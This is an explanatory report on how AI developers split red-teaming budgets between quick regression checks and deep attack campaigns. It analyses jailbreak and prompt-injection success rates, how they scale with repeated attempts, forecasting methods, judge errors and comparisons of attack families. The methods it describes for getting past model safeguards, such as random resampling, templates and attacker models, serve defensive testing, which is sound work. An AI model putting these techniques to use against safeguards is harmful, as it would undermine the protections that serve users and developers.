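# Dividing a red-teaming budget between quick checks and deep searches

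## Quick checks, deep campaigns and the budget they share

Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses before others do. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines red teaming for AI systems as structured testing, often with adversarial methods, that looks for flaws and vulnerabilities, including unforeseen behaviour. Companies that build chatbots, coding assistants and other products on large language models red-team them before release, and often again afterwards.

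Developers repeat red-teaming because their systems keep changing. A change is any edit that can alter the system's behaviour, such as new weights (the numbers a model learns in training), a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), a new filter or a new tool. Almost no developer can afford to test every version thoroughly, so they tend to use two kinds of test. A quick check is a short, cheap, automated adversarial test that runs on every change. A deep campaign is a long, expensive search for new weaknesses that runs at intervals or before major releases. Both draw on the same budget, so somebody has to decide how to divide it.

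### Attacks, judges and success rates

Most attacks on language models arrive as text. NIST's glossary defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user to get around restrictions on its outputs, for instance by drawing out an answer that the model would normally refuse. Prompt injection exploits the fact that a language model receives instructions and data as a single run of text, so words from an untrusted source can be mistaken for instructions from a trusted one. The injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if a third party plants it in something the model will read later, such as a web page or an email. The victim of an indirect injection is often the user.

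A system's resistance to such attacks depends on more than its underlying model. VentureBeat reported an example from Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model. In a restricted coding environment, a prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. For this reason, a new tool or interface counts as a change. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that developers keep security evaluations under version control, because an update to the model or the prompt can alter behaviour even when the application's code stays the same.

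The judge decides whether an attack worked. It may be a human reviewer, a small model that classifies harmful text, a general-purpose language model with a written rubric, or a search for refusal phrases. NIST describes automated red teaming as a loop in which an attacker model writes an attempt, the target responds, and the judge scores the response. The attacker can then revise the attempt without human involvement.

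Target calls are a convenient unit for the whole budget. Each response drawn from the system under test counts as one call, even when several come from one batched request. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) prefer target calls to raw computation because every attack has to query the target and anyone can count queries, whereas outsiders cannot see how much computation a closed model uses for each. They also prefer them because providers limit access and may suspend accounts that send too many suspicious queries. These restrictions affect an outside attacker much more than a developer testing its own system, who is limited by money and machine time.

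The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR). ASR@N is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Suppose a tester has 100 requests that the system should refuse, and 3 of them get a harmful answer on the first attempt. The tester keeps trying the other 97, up to 100 attempts each, and by the end 20 of the 100 requests have gotten a harmful answer. Then ASR@1 is 3% and ASR@100 is 20%, even though the system, requests and attack method are the same.

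Most of the money in adversarial testing goes to attacks that fail. In this example, if the tester drops each request as soon as it breaks, the 80 requests that never break use 8,000 calls, and the 20 that do break use at most 1,703 in total.

The rate counts requests rather than attempts, which makes it easy to misread. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes an earlier study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study's own method had 392 tries at each request, while the rival's figure was based on a single final response. If tries are independent, a request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the two figures measure different things. An ASR means very little unless it is reported with N, the number of tries per request.

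The judge distorts the figure too. For single attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected score as

measured rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

where p is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example two systems both give way exactly half the time, and the judge is right on 80% of the responses from each. One system scores 46% and the other 60%, because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each. For a developer who compares this week's version with last week's, that is an awkward result. A new version that merely phrases its refusals differently could look like a weaker one.

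### Two kinds of test

Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. In continuous integration, they merge code changes often and run automatic tests on each one, so that mistakes show up soon after they are made. The tests act as a gate, and a version that fails goes no further. According to *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), teams that want to release quickly without losing quality need such gates to run automatically.

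A quick check is this kind of gate for attacks. It usually relies on a replay set, a stored collection of attacks that worked before, which the developer reruns on each new version. This is a good way to catch a regression, a weakness that a change introduces or brings back, as long as some attack in the set exposes it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends turning the attacks a red team discovers into automated tests and not releasing any new version that fails one.

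That rule is harder to apply than it sounds because a language model can respond differently each time to the same input. An attack that works once in fifty tries will fail five replays in a row about nine times out of ten. Even a reliable pass covers only the attacks in the set, so if a change introduces a vulnerability that none of them reaches, the quick check will usually miss it.

Deep campaigns have more in common with fuzzing. Fuzzing a program means feeding it generated inputs, often very many, until it crashes or otherwise fails. A typical fuzzer starts from a few sample inputs (the seeds), alters them at random, and keeps the altered versions that reach parts of the program no earlier input had reached. Several red-teaming tools borrow this idea. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), for example, describes its method as applying fuzzing principles to language models, with prompts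 as the inputs and successful prompts kept for regression tests.

In a deep campaign, people or attacker models look for attacks nobody has tried, and use each result to choose the next attempt. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, measured what this adds. They first sent stored test prompts to a range of models unchanged. Then they let an attacker model rework prompts from the same collections over 1,000 rounds (3,200 for tests of agents that use tools), steering later rounds towards the kinds of risk where earlier ones had found failures. The adaptive search produced a higher failure rate and more serious failures for every model that had a baseline for comparison. This seems to be solid evidence that replaying stored prompts misses a good deal. Zhang and colleagues do not present the higher rate as an estimate of how often models fail in ordinary use, and a search that returns to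 where it has already succeeded will show a high failure rate.

Sometimes the search finds a new type of attack. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained only to attack its other models. An early version found a new class of direct prompt injection that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. A replay set could not have included this attack, because nobody had thought of it yet. By July 2026, after OpenAI had trained newer models against GPT‑Red's attacks, the success rate on GPT-5.6 Sol was below 10%.

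A campaign cannot keep up with a changing model because it examines only one version, and the next change may undo its conclusions within a day. NIST notes that evaluations in general measure a model's vulnerabilities at one moment, and that they may underestimate what an attacker with more time, more resources or better luck would find. So a campaign that finds nothing is weaker evidence of safety than its cost might suggest.

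Quick checks and deep campaigns depend on each other. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which testers search for inputs that break the system during an exploration stage, then turn a selection of the successful attacks into reproducible tests during a consolidation stage. Campaigns keep the replay set from becoming outdated, and quick checks help the developer keep the benefit of earlier discoveries when the system is updated. The two can sometimes use the same technique. Zhang and colleagues designed their loop to work as either a short check in continuous integration or a larger review before a release, with the developer mainly choosing how many rounds to run and how often.

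### What uses up the budget

Calls to the target are the easiest part of the budget to count, and their number varies widely by method. Alotaibi and Ahmed report a median of 24 target calls per harmful request for their own search, against up to 10,000 for an earlier method that they consider impractical for continuous integration. Their figure is probably low. The same judge guided the search and scored the results, and the search stopped as soon as that judge marked a success, so a stricter judge would have meant more calls.

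The attacking model costs money as well. Because some methods reduce calls to the target by having the attacker rewrite a prompt repeatedly before sending it, He and colleagues count the attacker's calls separately. None of the existing attacker-model methods they tested kept calls to both models low. Developers may also spend heavily on training the attacker before the first attack. OpenAI trained GPT‑Red with about as much computation as some of its largest post-training runs, post-training being the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from raw text. A developer can spread that expense over many campaigns, but few could afford it.

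Judging also uses part of the budget. An automated judge has to read nearly every response, so judge calls rise in step with target calls, and its mistakes create work for people. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave identical responses to eight automated judges. On the same 520 responses from one model, the attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge, while a human annotator put it at 5.0%.

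The errors behind those rates matter more for the budget than the rates themselves. The annotator found 48 real successes among 1,040 responses from two models. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 and raised 6 false alarms among the other 992 responses, while Llama Guard 3 missed 3 and raised 20 false alarms. In a campaign of 2,000,000 calls, nearly all of them failed attacks, these error rates would produce around 12,000 false alarms from the HarmBench classifier and 40,000 from Llama Guard 3. The labels come from a single annotator and two fairly old models, so the rates will differ elsewhere. Still, even a judge with a tenth of the HarmBench classifier's false-alarm rate would leave more than a thousand false alarms for someone to review. A second automated judge can reduce that number, but it requires more judge calls.

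The budget for human work has to cover some of the attacking as well as the review. OpenAI calls human red teaming time-intensive and hard to scale. In one comparison on a fixed set of prompt injection scenarios, GPT‑Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, while human red-teamers broke it in 13%. This suggests that machines will take over more of the searching, though they may be slower to take over the review.

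Testing also delays any release that has to wait for it. If a developer makes 40 changes a month and holds each one for an hour-long check, the delays total 40 hours, much of which can run overnight. Holding each change for a week-long campaign isn't feasible, because a month's changes would take 40 weeks to test. Developers therefore tend to run campaigns alongside ordinary development, or just before the few releases that are important enough to wait.

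### A running example

In this example, which uses invented round numbers, a developer has a budget of 1,000,000 target calls a month. The system changes 40 times a month, or about twice every working day, and a deep campaign uses 2,000,000 calls. For simplicity, the costs of attacking, judging and reviewing rise in proportion to target calls, so the number of calls represents all of them.

If the whole budget goes to quick checks, each change gets 25,000 calls, enough for 250 attempts at each of the 100 requests in the earlier example. The developer could instead cover about a thousand requests at 24 calls each, or two at 10,000 calls each. But the developer would never run a deep campaign, so a kind of attack missing from the replay set may well stay unknown until an outsider uses it.

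Now suppose the whole budget goes to campaigns. The developer saves for two months to pay for one, while 80 changes go live with no adversarial test. If one of the first changes reintroduces an old weakness, that weakness may stay live for most of the two months. A weakness's exposure time is how long it is live before the developer finds it. In this case, a cheap replay on the day of the change might have cut the exposure time to almost nothing.

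Between these extremes the budget ties the two choices together. If each quick check uses q calls, the checks take 40q calls a month, and the developer can afford a campaign every

2,000,000 / (1,000,000 − 40q) months.

A campaign runs every four months when each change gets 12,500 calls, but only every ten months when each gets 20,000. The last few thousand calls per change greatly delay the next campaign.

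To choose the q that keeps exposure to serious weaknesses as low as possible, a developer needs to know the benefit of each choice as well as its cost. The formula gives only the cost. The benefit depends on how quickly attacks begin to succeed as the number of attempts grows, and on how many of the weaknesses introduced by a change an old attack would reveal.

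## How attack success grows with the number of attempts

A developer dividing a budget between short and long tests needs to know how much extra attempts increase attack success. Going from 100 attempts per request to 10,000 can cost up to a hundred times as much, and the attacks might succeed on four times as many requests or on hardly any more.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Much of the evidence comes from a very simple attack. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made small random changes to a harmful request and sent it to a model, repeating this with fresh changes until the model gave a harmful answer or the attempts ran out. In text, they changed letters and capitalisation but kept the request readable. In images and audio, they changed things like the font or background noise. The attacker learns nothing from one attempt to the next and needs no access to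 the model's internals, so the results come close to showing what repetition can achieve by itself.

The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing models, and allowed up to 10,000 attempts at each. GPT-4o judged the responses, and people reviewed every one it flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests when asked each one once, in plain form. Best-of-N raised this to 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. Against GPT-4o, the method succeeded on 89% of requests after 10,000 attempts. Both models date from 2024, so these rates are of historical interest, but later research has relied heavily on the shape of the curves.

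On the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the successful attacks came within the first 100 of the 10,000 allowed attempts. On the Gemini models, the share was only 22% to 30%. Running 100 attempts on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half the requests.

Luck also played a large part. When Hughes and colleagues resent a successful text prompt unchanged, it worked only about 30% of the time on average. But the random changes helped too. Across 500 attempts on the strongest models, prompts with random changes succeeded on at least 3.5 times as many requests as resending the plain text.

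The curves for different models had a similar form, which Hughes and colleagues described with the formula

−log(ASR@N) ≈ aN^(−b)

where a and b are constants that they fitted separately for each model. When the success rate is high, −log(ASR) is almost equal to the share of requests that remain unbroken. The formula then describes a power law, in which ten times as many attempts always multiply the unbroken share by the same factor. If b is 0.3, that factor is about one half. At low success rates the two quantities differ. With 20% of requests broken, for example, the unbroken share is 0.8 but −log(ASR) is 1.6. Later work often fits the unbroken share directly, as roughly N to the power −α, and α is the scaling exponent.

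A law like this is useful if it lets a tester stop early. Hughes and colleagues fitted theirs to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the success rate at 10,000. For text, they were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. The predictions were consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest success rates, a bias that also appears in later work.

### Results by number of attempts in 2026

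Few recent system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests, show how attack success rises with repeated attempts. VentureBeat compared 2026 safety documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and found that only Anthropic's did. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score.

Most of the available figures concern prompt injection. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 covers several developers' models on one benchmark of indirect injections, with up to 15 attempts. VentureBeat's report on the Claude Opus 4.6 card gives rates for up to 200 attempts, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the late-2025 figures for that model. The tests differ, so the rows below are not a ranking. The fourth column gives the success rate calculated as if every scenario were equally hard and every attempt independent.

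| Model and test | 1 attempt | More attempts | If equally hard | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% at 100 | 99% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | 100% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect injection benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% at 15 | 38% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8, indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 | 7% | Anthropic |
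| Claude Opus 5, indirect injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 | 3% | Anthropic |

In every row, repeated attempts raised the success rate a great deal, but by less than the simple calculation predicts, probably because some scenarios are much harder than others. A few easy scenarios account for most first-attempt successes, and once an attack has succeeded on those, further attempts at them don't raise the rate.

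Anthropic's adaptive tests show the unevenness more clearly because they count both attempts and scenarios. In these tests, the attacker has already practised on the scenarios and makes 200 attempts at each. Against Claude Opus 4.8 in coding environments, 7% of attempts succeeded. If that rate had applied evenly, at least one attempt would almost certainly have succeeded in each of the 40 scenarios, but in 17 of them none did. Against Claude Opus 5 operating a graphical interface, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios.

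Anthropic points out that real attackers usually cannot practise against the exact setting they will face, and that every repeated attempt makes detection more likely. An attack success rate at 200 attempts is therefore closer to a stress test than to a forecast of what will happen to users.

### Why the average follows a power law

The power law is odd because the chance that a single request stays unbroken should fall exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N. With p at 1%, that chance is 37% after 100 attempts but only 0.004% after 1,000.

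Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, went back to the Best-of-N data and checked the requests one at a time. Each one did follow the exponential curve. The average over all of them still followed a power law for most models, which falls far more slowly. (The title refers to earlier research on repeated attempts at mathematics and coding problems, where the same thing happens.)

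For example, suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of attempts at request A, 1% at request B and 0.1% at request C. The table gives the chance that each request remains unbroken.

| Attempts | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 96% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 42% |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 0.004% | 37% | 12% |
| 10,000 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.005% | 0.002% |

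Request A is almost certain to break within 100 attempts, and after that it contributes nothing to the average. Request B then accounts for most of the decline until it also breaks, leaving only C. Each column drops sharply, but the drops are far apart, so the average declines gradually until the last request breaks.

Across many requests, the slope depends on how many are very hard. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the distribution of success chances follows a matching power law close to zero. This means the share of requests with a success chance below some small value x is proportional to x^b. If b is 0.3, half as many requests have a chance below 0.1% as below 1%, and that number halves again for chances below 0.01%. After N attempts, the requests that still haven't succeeded are mostly those with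 a chance below about 1/N, so in this example, making ten times as many attempts halves their number.

This also explains an exception in the original data, where attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded faster than any power law would predict. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every request succeeded against that model within the sampling budget, so no group of very hard requests slowed the rise in the average success rate.

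Some of the difficulty seems to come from the requests themselves. When Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each one took, the rankings for most pairs of models correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. The correlation was only 0.3 to 0.5 for a model with a different type of defence, which suggests that changing the safeguards can change which requests are hard.

The hardest requests determine the long-run curve, but a short test gives the least information about them. If 100 attempts at a request all fail, its chance of success per attempt might be 0.5% or one in a million. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution to the success chances of all the requests together, treating any request with no successes as having an unknown chance too small to measure. On artificial data with a known exponent, the relative error of their estimate was about a tenth of the error from fitting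 a straight line to the success curve on logarithmic axes.

### Forecasting with SABER

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a forecasting method called SABER on this idea in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that the requests' success chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average success chance is α/(α + β). A small α means that many requests have a success chance very close to zero, so they are extremely hard to break.

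The tester makes n attempts at each request and counts the successes. A standard statistical procedure, maximum likelihood, then finds the α and β that make those counts most probable. With a Beta distribution, the unbroken share after many attempts is close to a constant multiplied by N^(−α). The constant depends on both parameters, but it cancels out if the tester starts from the success rate measured at n:

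ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)^α

The term (1 − ASR@n) is the share of requests that survived the short test, and (n/N)^α is the fraction of those that should also survive the longer one.

To test this, Feng and colleagues ran three attacks on two models with two judges, for a total of 12 combinations. They made 10,000 attempts at each of the 159 HarmBench requests so that they could check SABER's predictions. They then used SABER to predict ASR@1000 from a random 100 attempts per request. The mean error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a naive method that treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate.

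The naive method fails because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. For random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, the true ASR@1000 was 92.6%, as scored by one judge. The naive method predicted 77.2%, and SABER predicted 89.4%.

The short test takes 15,900 target calls, whereas 1,000 attempts at every request could take up to 159,000. In the running example, 15,900 calls is a plausible size for a quick check.

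The observed counts were statistically compatible with the Beta assumption in 9 of the 12 combinations. The forecasts remained fairly accurate in the other three, although SABER's remaining errors were more often underestimates of success than overestimates.

#### A worked example

Suppose an attack breaks 20% of requests within 100 attempts, and a developer wants to estimate its success rate at 10,000 attempts. The ratio n/N is 0.01. If α is 0.3, 0.01^0.3 is about 0.25, so about a quarter of the 80% of requests left unbroken after 100 attempts would still be unbroken after 10,000, and ASR@10,000 would be about 80%. If α is 0.1, 0.01^0.1 is about 0.63, and ASR@10,000 would be about 50%.

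The Beta distribution also implies a first-attempt success rate in each case. The row for α = 0.05 matches the earlier example, in which 3 of 100 requests broke on the first attempt and 20 broke within 100 attempts.

| α | Implied ASR@1 | ASR@100 | Forecast ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3% | 20% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.3% | 20% | 80% |

A test with one attempt per request would rank these three systems in the reverse of their order after 10,000 attempts. The system that looks safest on a single attempt is the least safe after 10,000 because its requests are all fairly hard but few are extremely hard, so repeated attempts often succeed. The ranking of attacks can also reverse as the budget grows.

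Even if the Beta assumption is right, the 80% is slightly too high, and the full Beta calculation gives 76%. The short formula works best when n is large compared with β, which would be about 90 here.

A larger α therefore means faster growth from the same starting point. At one point, Feng and colleagues write the opposite, that a small α is a sign that risk rises rapidly and a modest number of attempts will reach a high success rate, but this contradicts their own formula. Under that formula, raising the success rate from 20% at 100 attempts per request to 95% takes about a million attempts per request if α is 0.3, and about 100 trillion if α is 0.1.

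Published results sometimes allow a rough estimate of α without new testing. The Decoder's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are 33.6% at 10 attempts and 63% at 100, so the unbroken share fell from 66.4% to 37%, which gives an α of about 0.25. If that exponent held, 1,000 attempts would succeed about 79% of the time. Two points are very little data, though, and small errors in α matter more the further one extrapolates. If 20% are broken at 100 attempts, raising α from 0.15 to 0.25 raises the forecast for 10,000 attempts from 60% to 75%.

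#### More requests or more attempts

A tester with a fixed number of calls can spread them over many requests or concentrate them on a few. Feng and colleagues simulated this choice with 10,000 calls, an α of 0.4 and a β of 4. The estimate of α was most precise with about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests.

Their real data had only 159 requests, which limited how widely they could spread the calls. With about 8,000 calls, 50 attempts at each of the 159 requests had the lowest mean error of the three options they tried, at 2.15 points. The other two were close, at 2.19 for 100 attempts at each of 80 requests and 2.27 for 200 attempts at each of 40. With about 800 calls, 10 attempts at each of 80 requests did best, at 2.98 points, compared with 3.42 for 5 attempts at each of the 159. They label these two budgets 80,000 and 8,000, but multiplying the requests by the attempts gives a tenth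 of that.

For measuring the curve accurately, the results favour adding requests first, as long as each one gets about 10 attempts, and using any remaining budget for more attempts per request once the requests run out. A tester who wants to find as many weaknesses as possible may need a different split, since 10 attempts will rarely break a request that succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

### Departures from a fixed exponent

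*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) found that the growth does not always follow a power law. It compared plain harmful requests with requests that carried extra text optimised to weaken the model's refusals. With plain requests, the share that had not yet succeeded fell as a power of the number of attempts. With the added text, that share fell exponentially on weaker models such as Llama-3.2-3B, but still followed a power law on GPT-Turbo-4.5, a stronger model.

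Halder and colleagues explain the switch through the hardest requests. In ordinary conditions, some requests have a success chance arbitrarily close to zero, and these keep the curve shallow. A strong enough attack gives every request at least some minimum chance of breaking. The unbroken share then behaves roughly like

C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

where k is the number of attempts, ν plays the part of the scaling exponent, and μ reflects that minimum chance. The exponential term eventually dominates. If even the hardest request breaks once in 100 attempts on average, 1,000 attempts will leave almost nothing unbroken.

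Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, offers a more mundane explanation. Any finite set of requests has a hardest member, and once attacks have succeeded on all the others, the average decays exponentially, as it does for that one request. The three-request table shows this happening between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts. Biroli drew random subsets from a collection of 400 requests and found that the exponential phase began later in larger subsets, as one would expect if the size of the set caused it.

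The two accounts are hard to separate with the existing data. A strong attack raises the success chance of every request, so it would also sooner reach the point where only the hardest request is left. Repeating Halder and colleagues' comparison with many more requests would help. Until then, a sudden drop near the end of a test is weak evidence about the system, because it may depend on only a few requests.

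Biroli's more serious objection is to the fixed exponent. In experiments on small open models with up to 10,000 attempts per request, the measured exponent kept rising, from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Biroli proposes that the difficulty of requests follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Under this assumption, extremely hard requests are rarer than a Beta distribution implies, and the power law gradually steepens.

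This alternative gave better long-range forecasts. Biroli fitted both methods to at most 100 attempts per request and extrapolated to 10,000, a much longer extrapolation than Feng and colleagues tested. The Beta method typically misjudged the unbroken share by a factor of about 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on another, while Biroli's was off by a factor of about 1.2 on both. The models had 3 and 7 billion parameters, and in most experiments Biroli added random noise inside the model instead of altering the text, so the result may not carry over to larger systems.

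It does fit the earlier evidence, though. If the exponent rises with the number of attempts, a forecast that holds it fixed will predict too few successes. Hughes and colleagues saw this bias in their most vulnerable models, and Feng and colleagues saw it in SABER. The simple formula therefore probably gives a low estimate, especially when a developer extrapolates by a factor of 100.

The estimate would be too high in the common situation where a given attack cannot break some requests, for instance because a filter blocks them every time. A short test cannot distinguish these requests from very hard ones. Feng and colleagues describe a version of their model that allows for impossible requests, in which success levels off below 100%. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares four families of attack by the computing resources they use, and also uses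 a curve that levels off.

### Limits of the forecast

A scaling exponent applies only to one combination of attack, target, judge and set of requests. If any of these changes, the tester has to measure the exponent again.

The choice of attack can shift the whole curve. Best-of-N needed about 6,000 attempts per request to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Hughes and colleagues combined it with another known technique, it needed only 274 to reach the same rate. A forecast from the plain attack would have badly overstated the effort an attacker needed. The target matters just as much for a developer who changes it twice a day, because an exponent measured last week describes an older version of the system. The set of requests also matters, because adding a few very hard ones can flatten the curve even if the model hasn't changed.

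Judges cause a subtler problem, since their false alarms accumulate with the number of attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 0.6% of responses from a system that never gives a harmful answer, and the errors occur at random, the system will have an ASR of about 45% after 100 attempts and more than 99% after 1,000. The HarmBench classifier had roughly this false-alarm rate in Wan and colleagues' comparison of judges. False alarms also give every request a minimum chance of being counted as broken on each attempt, so they alone can produce an exponential curve.

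In Biroli's data, one automated judge flagged 4.4% of responses as unsafe, while another flagged 0.3% of the same responses. A blind human audit found that 14% of the responses flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the second. Biroli's forecasts stayed accurate with the stricter judge and when both judges had to agree, so the findings about the curve's shape do not depend on the lenient judge, but the absolute success rates do.

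Human review removes most false alarms but can make the measured success rate too low. In the Best-of-N experiments, an attack usually stopped when the judge reported a success. If a reviewer later rejected that success, the request was recorded as unbroken even though it had not received all its attempts. Hughes and colleagues think this is why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 appeared to flatten at high N. A tester can avoid this problem by resuming the attack after each rejected success.

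Even with a perfect judge, a forecast does not extend to kinds of attack that nobody has tried. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, warned that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through a system that had withstood 6,000 attempts at prompt injection. If those attempts were independent and of the same general kind, their failure would put the success rate of that kind below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence, but would not limit the success rate of other kinds. OpenAI's GPT‑Red, for example, discovered a new class of injection that no curve fitted to older attacks would have predicted.

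## Which attacks pay off on a small budget and which on a large one

A scaling curve describes a single attack, and a developer has dozens to choose from. Some attacks achieve most of their successes in the first few calls, while others become effective only after a hundred, so a quick check and a deep campaign need different attacks.

### Three families of attack

The simplest attacks insert each harmful request into a fixed template, which is a piece of text written once, such as a fictional setting or an unusual format. A set usually contains only a handful of templates. If the target always responds the same way to the same input, repeating a failed template won't help, so the attack on that request ends once the tester has tried them all.

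Random resampling, the approach of Best-of-N, never runs out of variants to send, but the tester learns nothing from a failed attempt.

In model-written attacks, an attacker model writes each prompt, usually based on the target's last refusal. This can make each call to the target more effective, although a refusal that never varies provides little information for improving the next prompt.

### Eleven attacks at equal budgets

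A study by He and colleagues compared 11 published attacks from these families on 200 HarmBench requests and five models. Each attack had the same limit of 100 calls to the target model per request and stopped at its first success. Every response counted toward the limit, including refusals and responses to warm-up calls.

On Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, the ranking of two attacks reversed as the budget grew. TAP, in which an attacker model builds and prunes a tree of candidate prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. By 100 calls, Best-of-N had reached 96.0% and TAP 91.5%. The gap at 5 calls is 34 of 200 requests, too large to attribute to chance. The gap at 100 calls is only 9 requests, which is weaker evidence of a real difference, especially since a single automated judge scored the responses and its false alarms accumulate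 over 100 attempts.

Of the three attacks, fixed templates worked best on a small budget. One template from a set called CodeAttack succeeded on 62% of requests with its first call, a higher rate than Best-of-N reached in ten calls. Using all eight templates raised the rate to 95.5%, after which the set had no more to try.

The results at the end of the budget varied a good deal from one target to another:

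| Attack | Family | Calls allowed | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | Fixed templates | 8 | 95.5% | 83.5% | 89.0% |
| Best-of-N | Random resampling | 100 | 96.0% | 71.0% | 54.5% |
| TAP | Model-written | 100 | 91.5% | 22.5% | 85.0% |
| ReNeLLM | Model-written | 100 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 98.5% |

Best-of-N did far better than TAP on gpt-oss-120b and far worse on GPT-4o. He et al. think the gpt-oss models' very uniform refusals hampered another model-written attack that relies on the target's responses. The same may be true of TAP. ReNeLLM, which combines a model's rewriting with fixed scenarios, did best on all five models and needed an average of only 3.9 target calls per request.

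*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in a larger comparison of 30 attacks on 10 models. On GPT-5.1, attacks that sample many candidates succeeded 50.9% of the time on average, while attacks that learn from the target's responses succeeded 26.8% of the time. On GPT-4, the averages were 45.0% and 71.5%, respectively. Each attack ran with its own default settings, so the budgets were not equal, but the size of the reversal makes it unlikely that any one type of attack is best for every system.

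Templates also go out of date, so a set that did well last year may be a poor test of this year's model. In a test on newer models with 20 calls per request, He and colleagues found that CodeAttack succeeded on 33% of requests against GPT-5 and 11% against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Best-of-N succeeded on 7% against GPT-5 and 2% against Gemini. A new attack that combined elements of all three families reached 85% on GPT-5, 80% on Gemini and 46% on Claude. On Claude it did better without its template, at 57%, which suggests that the model had learned to recognise that kind of text.

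These comparisons may underrate model-written attacks, because the attacker model had only 7 billion parameters. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), which covers more than 500 attacker-target pairs, warns that traditional prompting methods may stop working once the target is more capable than the attacker. Giving the attacker model a more detailed assessment of each failure also helps. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used this method to reach 78% on GPT-4.1-mini within 10 calls, against 39% to 67% for three older methods. The same method reached only 19% on Claude Haiku 5.5.

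Whether a budget is small depends on how many requests the developer spreads it over. In the running example, a quick check of 12,500 calls allows 125 attempts at each of 100 requests, which is enough for resampling to catch up with other attacks on some models. With 1,000 requests, it allows only 12 attempts each, and templates or a good attacker model would probably find more than resampling.

### Target calls or computation

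Counting target calls leaves out the computation the attacker model uses. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. They estimate that a model uses about two FLOPs per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) it processes. The count for a template attack then covers the target and the judge, and a model-written attack adds the attacker model's operations.

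The strongest argument for measuring budgets in computation rather than queries comes from attacks that use the target's internal gradients to choose their wording. In the one Ehghaghi and colleagues tested, each step counts as a single query but runs 128 candidate prompts through the target. On Qwen2.5-7B, that attack needed about 18 times as much computation as a template attack to succeed on half the requests. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* also found that prompting attacks tend to use computation more efficiently than optimisation attacks.

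Measuring the budget in computing operations instead of queries can reverse the ranking of attacks, even among those that need no access to the model's internals. Against Qwen3-4B with 10 queries per request, a model-written attack succeeded on 98% of requests and a template attack on 86%. But the template attack needed 21 trillion operations per request to reach a 50% success rate, while the model-written one needed 31 trillion.

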